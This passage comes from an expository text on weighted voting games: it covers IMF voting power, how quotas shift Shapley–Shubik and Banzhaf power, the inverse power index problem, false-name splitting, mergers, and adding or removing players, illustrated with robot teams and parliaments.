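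In April 2017, the United States had 16.53% of the votes in the IMF, Japan 6.16% and China 6.09% (IMF, *Executive Directors and voting power*, 2017). These shares have changed little since. Nordquist and Christoph's *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (2024) describes the review due in 2028 as the first opportunity since 2010 for a significant change.

Power depends on the quota as well as the weights. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* explains that a reform of its executive board needed the approval of three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes. The members other than the United States have only 83.47%, so the United States has a veto. Japan and China together have 12.25%, too little to block an amendment on their own. The board reform, agreed in 2010, took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress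 approved it.

Cutting the US share by about 1.5 percentage points would end this veto, while the same cut to a 30% share would not. But redistributing votes also requires an 85% majority, so the United States can block it. Nordquist and Christoph report that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role. They predict that other countries will regard the 2028 review as illegitimate if large members such as China and India do not gain votes.

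### How power moves with the quota

A designer who cannot change the weights can still redistribute power by changing the quota. The table shows the Shapley–Shubik indices for weights of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, using the earlier counts of joining orders for quotas 1 to 5 and adding the higher quotas. Two quotas that add up to 10 give the same indices, because a player who is pivotal in a joining order at one quota is pivotal in the reverse order at the other.

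| Quota | Weight 3 | Each weight 2 | Each weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 or 8 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 or 7 | 43.3% | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| 4 or 6 | 36.7% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 23.3% | 6.7% |
| Average over all nine quotas | 33.3% | 22.2% | 11.1% |

A player's power, averaged over all possible quotas, is exactly proportional to its weight, although power does not rise or fall steadily as the quota increases. If the weights total 9, a player with weight 3 raises the running total by 3 when it joins, so in any joining order it is pivotal for exactly three of the nine possible quotas. The same argument works for any whole-number weights, so choosing the quota at random makes each player's expected power proportional to its weight. Zick's *On Random Quotas and Proportional Representation in Weighted Voting Games* shows that power is also close to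 proportional at many individual quotas if the weights follow certain distributions.

The quota can matter greatly even when the weights are almost equal. Suppose three parties have 101, 100 and 99 seats. With a quota of 151, any two of them win, and each has a third of the power. With a two-thirds quota of 200, the two smaller parties together fall one seat short, so the largest has a veto and two-thirds of the power.

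Bachrach, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Characterization of Voting Power for Discrete Weight Distributions*, study this effect in a model where each voter picks one of n parties at random. With enough voters, all parties are about the same size, and coalitions with the same number of parties have nearly the same total weight. If the quota is well away from these totals, all parties are very likely to have equal power. If the quota equals the expected total of only a few parties, the weakest party has on average about half of an equal share of power. When there are many parties and the quota is near half of all votes, this difference almost disappears.

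The quota matters much less when the weights are spread out. In *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights*, Filmus, Oren and Soundararajan (2016) consider weights drawn independently and uniformly between zero and a maximum. Except at very low or very high quotas, the strongest of n players has about 2/n of the power on average and the weakest about 2/n². With 20 players, these shares are about 10% and 0.5%.

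### Choosing a quota to help or harm a player

Whoever sets the quota may want to strengthen or weaken a particular player. In *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games*, Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues show that changing the quota can multiply the heaviest player's Shapley–Shubik index by up to n, the number of players. With weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, for example, all five players have equal power at a quota of 1, and the heaviest has all the power at a quota of 5. The heaviest player always keeps at least 1/n of the power, but the quota can turn lighter players into dummies.

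They also give a fast way to check whether any quota makes a given player a dummy. Such a quota exists exactly when some heavier player outweighs all the players lighter than itself combined. In the Bundestag, the Greens have 85 seats, and the two lighter parties, the Left and the SSW, have 65 together. A quota of 546 seats would make the Left a dummy, because a winning coalition could then leave out at most 84 seats, so it would need the Greens' 85 but not the Left's 64. The Greens would have a veto and as much power as the CDU/CSU.

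For fairness, a designer may want every heavier player to have strictly more power than every lighter one, but this is sometimes impossible. Zuckerman and colleagues prove that no quota achieves it for three or more players if each weight exceeds the sum of all smaller ones, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. Whatever the quota, two of the three lightest players are interchangeable and so have equal power.

Deciding which of two quotas gives a player more power is much harder than checking for a dummy. Zuckerman and colleagues prove it is PP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem of deciding whether more than half of a huge number of cases have some easily checked property. Researchers believe PP-complete problems are harder than NP problems. With small weights, however, a designer can calculate the index at both quotas by dynamic programming and compare the two values.

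### Working back from power to weights

The general design task is called the inverse power index problem. *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem* (2012) formulates it as a minimisation. If β is the desired distribution of power, φ(q; w) is the distribution produced by quota q and weights w, and d measures the distance between them, the designer looks for the game that minimises

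d(φ(q; w), β).

The minimum is often above zero, because a fixed number of players can form only finitely many games. Two players can have equal power, or one can have all of it, but no weights give them 60% and 40%. With three players, the only possible Shapley–Shubik distributions, apart from the order of the players, are:

- 100%, 0% and 0%
- 50%, 50% and 0%
- 66.7%, 16.7% and 16.7%
- 33.3% each

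Adding players makes more distributions possible, but some targets stay out of reach. Suppose the target gives one player 75% of the power, another 25% and everyone else nothing. With three players, the closest possible distribution is 66.7%, 16.7% and 16.7%, and its differences from the target add up to a third of the total power. *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) found by computer that no game with up to 15 players comes closer.

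Finding the best weights is also hard. In *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games*, Diakonikolas and Pavlou (2019) study the problem of finding weights that, with a fixed quota, produce a target distribution of power exactly, or proving that none exist. They prove that, for both standard indices, this problem lies outside the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems that extends NP, unless the hierarchy has only finitely many levels, which most researchers believe is false.

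Exact methods work only for small groups. *On the inverse power index problem* turns the search for weights and a quota into an integer program. de Keijzer, Klos and Zhang (2012), in *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally*, instead list every weighted voting game with n players, calculate each game's power indices and keep the game closest to the target distribution. The running time grows roughly as 2^(n²), but a user can stop the enumeration early and take the best game found so far.

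For larger groups, designers use approximate methods. Most start with a guess, calculate the power indices, adjust the weights of players whose power is too high or too low, and repeat. Dennis Leech used such a method for the EU Council and the IMF. De Keijzer and colleagues point out that these methods do not guarantee the best answer. Newer algorithms guarantee a result close to the target in a reasonable time, but the one for the Shapley–Shubik index works only if a close match exists whose quota is not too extreme.

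### Designing a team of agents

The designer of a robot team usually cannot choose the quota, because the task determines it. An iterative method by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings takes the quota as given and adjusts only the weights. It is useful when the designer can decide how to distribute the resource, for example by choosing which robot gets which battery.

If the designer moves one hour of battery life from the 3-hour robot to a 1-hour robot, the game [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1] becomes [5; 2, 2, 2, 2, 1]. Any three robots can then do the job but no two can, so all five have equal power. If each robot independently works 90% of the time, the probability that the team fails falls from 2.2% to 0.9%.

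If the robots' capacities are fixed as well, the designer cannot adjust the weights or the quota, but can still add robots or pay them by a rule that does not depend on their power.

The results on nearly equal weights are useful when a designer can divide the work into tasks of different sizes. Suppose each robot in a fleet has slightly more or less than 10 units of battery life. If a task needs 30 units, some teams of three will succeed and others will just fail, so small differences between batteries matter a great deal. If it needs 25, any three robots can do it, and the robots are interchangeable.

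## Splitting, merging and adding players

Every power index depends on who counts as a separate player. If rewards depend on a power index, an agent may earn more by registering under two names, merging with another agent or keeping a rival out of the game. Computer scientists call the use of several names false-name manipulation.

### One player under two names

Aziz and colleagues compare three games in which three players have weight 2 each, and one of them splits into two players with weight 1. The player has a third of the power before the split. Its combined power afterwards depends on the quota:

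| Game | After the split | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| [6; 2, 2, 2] | [6; 2, 2, 1, 1] | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| [5; 2, 2, 2] | [5; 2, 2, 1, 1] | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| [4; 2, 2, 2] | [4; 2, 2, 1, 1] | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a quota of 6, a coalition needs everyone, so all names have equal power and a player with two names has two of the four shares. With a quota of 5, a coalition can be one unit of weight short of the total, so it needs only one of the two false names, while both players with weight 2 keep their veto. With a quota of 4, the split has no effect.

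Whether a split increases a player's power can also depend on the index. In [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], the first player has 40% of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index and 29% on the normalised Banzhaf index. If it splits into two players with weight 1, all six players have equal power, and the two new players together have 33% on both indices.

The same thing can happen with the five robots that share €900. If the job takes 9 hours, all five have to work and each earns €180. The owner of the 3-hour robot could instead register it as three 1-hour robots and collect three of seven equal shares, or €386. If the job takes 5 hours, registering it as a 2-hour robot and a 1-hour robot would reduce the owner's Shapley–Shubik payment from €360 to €300.

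### How much a split can change

In a game with n players, according to Aziz and colleagues, splitting into two can multiply a player's Shapley–Shubik index by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2. To see why, fix an order of the other players and consider the gaps where the original player would have been pivotal. After the split, a false name can be pivotal only in one of these gaps. For each gap, there are at most 2n ways to place the two names so that one of them is pivotal there:

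- 2 ways with both names in the gap
- n − 1 ways with only the first name in the gap
- n − 1 ways with only the second name in the gap

Each pivotal ordering in the old game produces at most 2n pivotal orderings in the new one, while the total number of orderings grows by a factor of n + 1.

The lower limit has a similar explanation. If the two names stand side by side where the original player was pivotal, one of them must be pivotal. They can stand in either order, so each old pivotal ordering produces at least two new ones, and the player keeps at least 2/(n + 1) of its power. With three players, the limits are a gain of one half and a loss of one half, which are reached in [6; 2, 2, 2] and [5; 2, 2, 2] respectively. With 99 players, a split can at most double a player's power but can divide it by 50.

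When a player splits its weight between two names, the names are pivotal a total of exactly twice as many times as the original player, and no other player is pivotal fewer times. The names' combined normalised Banzhaf index is therefore at most double the original player's. Their combined absolute index equals the original player's, because the number of possible coalitions also doubles.

The normalised index can still fall sharply. Suppose one player has 200 votes, 99 players have one vote each, and the quota is 150. The large player decides every vote alone, so its share is 100%. If it splits into two players with 100 votes each, their combined share falls to about 20%, because the small players decide the outcome whenever the two halves disagree.

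Using more than two names can be much worse. In [101; 100, 100], each player has half the power. If one of them splits into 100 players with one vote each, the other player is pivotal unless it comes first in the ordering, so the 100 names together have a Shapley–Shubik index of only 1/101.

### When several players split

In *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) let many players split at once. Suppose three large players have 10 units each, ten small players have 1 unit each, and a task needs all 40 units. Each of the 13 players has 7.7% of the power. If two of the large players split into single units, their units together give each of them 32% of the power, and the third large player drops to 3.2%. The third then has a strong reason to split too, which would give each of the three 25%, equal to its share of the weight.

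Gafni and colleagues prove that, whatever the splits, the large players' combined Shapley–Shubik index is never more than twice their share of the weight. The normalised Banzhaf index has no such limit. They also conjecture that no combination of splits can cut the large players' combined Shapley–Shubik index by more than half. They found no exception in about 1.2 billion comparisons of small games, where the largest reduction was a factor of 1.96.

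### Mergers and takeovers

A merger reverses a split, so it can also raise or lower the players' combined power. If the two 1-hour robots merge, the 5-hour job becomes [5; 3, 2, 2, 2], and their combined payment rises from €120 to €150. The 3-hour robot gains more, going from €360 to €450, because it can now complete the job with any one other robot. The two original 2-hour robots lose €60 each. But if the job needs all the robots, merging always reduces the merging robots' combined payment.

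In an annexation, one player takes over another's weight and keeps the whole payoff, so it gains if that payoff is higher than its own was before. Aziz and colleagues give a short proof that annexation never lowers a player's Shapley–Shubik index, a result they credit to Felsenthal and Machover. However, annexation can lower a player's normalised Banzhaf index. In [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the largest player's index falls from 33/69, or 47.8%, to 17/36, or 47.2%, if it takes over a player with weight 1.

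Annexing a smaller player can also help more than annexing a larger one. In [9; 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], a player with weight 3 can annex either the other player with weight 3 or the player with weight 2.

| Player annexed | New game | Normalised Banzhaf | Absolute Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 3 | [9; 6, 2, 1, 1, 1] | 8/20 = 40.0% | 8/16 = 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Weight 2 | [9; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1] | 7/17 = 41.2% | 7/16 = 43.8% | 45.0% |

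The paradox comes from normalisation. Annexing the larger player makes the annexer pivotal more often, but it increases the other players' counts by more. Rey and Rothe (2014) prove in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games Is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* that annexation never lowers the absolute Banzhaf index, so this index avoids the first problem too.

### Finding a profitable split

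Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether any profitable split exists is NP-hard for both indices. For the Banzhaf index, they multiply the numbers in a Partition problem by 8 to get the players' weights. Any coalition of these players then has either exactly half of their total weight or a weight at least 4 units away from half. They add a player with weight 2 and set the quota 2 units above half. If the numbers can't be divided into two groups with equal sums, the added player can never change a result, whether or not it splits. If they can, the player gains by splitting into two players with weight 1. Deciding whether a profitable split exists therefore solves Partition.

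This offers little protection when the weights are small. A player with 200 units has only 100 ways to split into two whole-number parts, and a computer can calculate the index for each split by dynamic programming. If the player's own weight is small but the other players' weights are large, the computer can estimate the indices by sampling.

Aziz and colleagues tested this approach on random games with 5 to 24 players, average weights of 200 and random quotas. They tried every way of splitting a player's weight into two whole numbers and found a profitable split in more than 95% of games for the Shapley–Shubik index and more than 92% for the Banzhaf index. Most splits were harmful, however, so a player who split at random would usually lose power.

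These results show that profitable splits are common, but the gains may be small, because any gain of more than 0.2 percentage points counted as profitable. The simulated player also knew everyone's weight, which an agent in an anonymous network may not know.

Deciding whether a merger increases the players' combined power is NP-hard for both power indices, but *Manipulation of Weighted Voting Games via Annexation and Merging* gives algorithms that find good mergers and takeovers when the weights are small.

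Rey and Rothe strengthened the hardness results for splitting and merging from NP-hard to PP-hard. Comparing a player's power at two quotas is also PP-hard. The stronger results raise the known difficulty of the worst cases, but they do not affect games with small weights.

### Adding and removing players

Someone outside the game can also add or remove players. In *Structural Control in Weighted Voting Games*, Rey and Rothe (2016) give the example of an organiser who invites extra people to a committee or schedules its meeting so that some members cannot attend.

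Removing even a very light player can change the power of the others. *Controlling weighted voting games by deleting or adding players* (Kaczmarek and Rothe, 2023) uses the game [6; 3, 3, 2, 1] as an example. If the player with weight 1 leaves, the player with weight 2 becomes a dummy, and the Shapley–Shubik index of each player with weight 3 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Their absolute Banzhaf index stays at 1/2.

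If the 3-hour robot were withdrawn from the 5-hour job, the remaining four robots could still finish it, and the payment to the owner of a 2-hour robot would rise from €210 to €375. The payment for the 3-hour robot would also rise by €165 if one of the 2-hour robots were withdrawn. Rey and Rothe note that a player always gains or loses as much from another player's departure as the other would from the first player's. They also show that removing one player can change another's index by at most 1/2.

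Adding players can give power to an existing player that had none. Luxembourg was a dummy in the European Economic Community's Council of 1958. When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, the game became [41; 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2]. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its 2 votes could now bring a coalition with 40 votes up to the quota.

In 1973 the weights and the quota changed along with the membership, but the basic model of adding or removing players keeps the quota fixed. A fixed quota suits a task such as lifting a crate, because the crate weighs the same after a robot leaves. Kaczmarek and Rothe also study a version that suits a legislature, in which the quota is a fixed share of the total weight.

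Choosing which players to add is harder, in the worst case, than calculating a player's power. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2024) prove that the problem is NP^PP-complete for both indices, whether the aim is to raise, lower or preserve a player's power. Such problems combine a search through many possible groups of players with a huge count to check each group.

Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025), in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*, prove that it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether removing players can lower a player's absolute Banzhaf index, keep it from rising or leave it unchanged. They argue that this hardness gives real protection against such control, because modern software can solve many NP-hard problems in practice but not NP^PP-complete ones.

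That argument is convincing only for large games with huge weights, like those in their proofs. They cite Britain's departure from the EU as a motive for studying the problem, but a government that wanted to know how another member's departure would affect its power would have had at most 27 cases to check. A parliament with six parties has few enough possibilities to check them all.

An attacker could cut a player's connections instead of removing the player. Kaczmarek, Rothe and Talmon study this in *Control by Adding or Deleting Edges in Graph-Restricted Weighted Voting Games*, where players can cooperate only through a network. In the tunnel example, cutting one link raised a 1-hour robot's power from 17% to 42%, so its owner would have a reason to jam a rival's radio.

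### Why parties split less easily than programs

A program can easily open a second account, and in an anonymous network the duplicate may be nearly impossible to detect. A political party that splits, however, needs two leaderships, two campaigns and two sets of loyal voters. Gafni and colleagues add that a split may not change a group's influence over decisions if both halves still vote together. Splitting matters more when parties bargain over money or posts. But once the halves have separate leaders, they may stop voting together, and then neither can rely on the other's seats.

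Electoral thresholds further discourage parties from splitting. Gafni and colleagues report that a party needed at least 3 seats to enter the Israeli parliament in 2021, so a party with fewer than 6 could not expect both halves to get in.

The split between the Left and the BSW in Germany shows how much an electoral threshold can matter. The table compares the actual 2025 result with two alternatives, assuming the same votes and a proportional division of the 630 seats.

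| | One united party | Two parties, both in parliament | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | About 95 | About 61 and 34 | 64 and 0 |
| Combined Shapley–Shubik index | 13.3% | 10.0% + 3.3% | 6.7% |
| CDU/CSU and SPD have a majority | No | No | Yes |

The split alone would not have changed the combined index, but the 5% threshold halved it. The comparison is rough because a united party might not have kept all of these voters.

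If the CDU and CSU acted separately in the Bundestag, the CDU's index would be 30.0% and the CSU's 6.7%, compared with 40.0% when they act together. The AfD would gain most, rising from 23.3% to 30.0%, because it and the CDU could form a majority without the CSU. If every other party refuses to work with the AfD, however, the CDU and CSU have a combined 58.3% of the power whether they act together or separately.

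Cabinet posts give parties less reason to split than a power index suggests, because parties receive posts roughly in proportion to their seats, and splitting does not add seats. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that each governing party also gets about one extra post, regardless of its weight. This would favour two parties over one, but only if both entered parliament and then the government.

### Defences

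The most direct defence is to verify identities, for example by tying each registered robot to a physical machine. In a network meant to be anonymous, where this does not work, a designer can charge for each name or set a minimum weight, similar to an electoral threshold. For the 9-hour job, a second name would earn the owner of the 3-hour robot an extra €120 and a third another €86, so a fee of €120 per extra name would remove the profit. Both measures also burden honest agents, and a minimum weight excludes small ones.

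Replacing the power index with the nucleolus, which Aziz and colleagues suggest studying, would not stop agents from gaining by splitting their weight among several names. When a job needs every name, all names are interchangeable. Any rule that divides the whole reward and gives interchangeable names equal shares then gives more to an agent with more names, unless the shares also depend on the weights.

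Paying in proportion to weight removes the incentive. The 3-hour robot earns €300 under one name, or €200 and €100 under two. For the 5-hour job, these payments are also the nucleolus, so no division is more stable. In other games, proportional payments reward agents who contribute nothing. In [5; 3, 2, 1], the player with weight 1 is a dummy but would still receive a sixth of the reward. The designer would also have to check the weights, since an agent could earn more by exaggerating its battery life.
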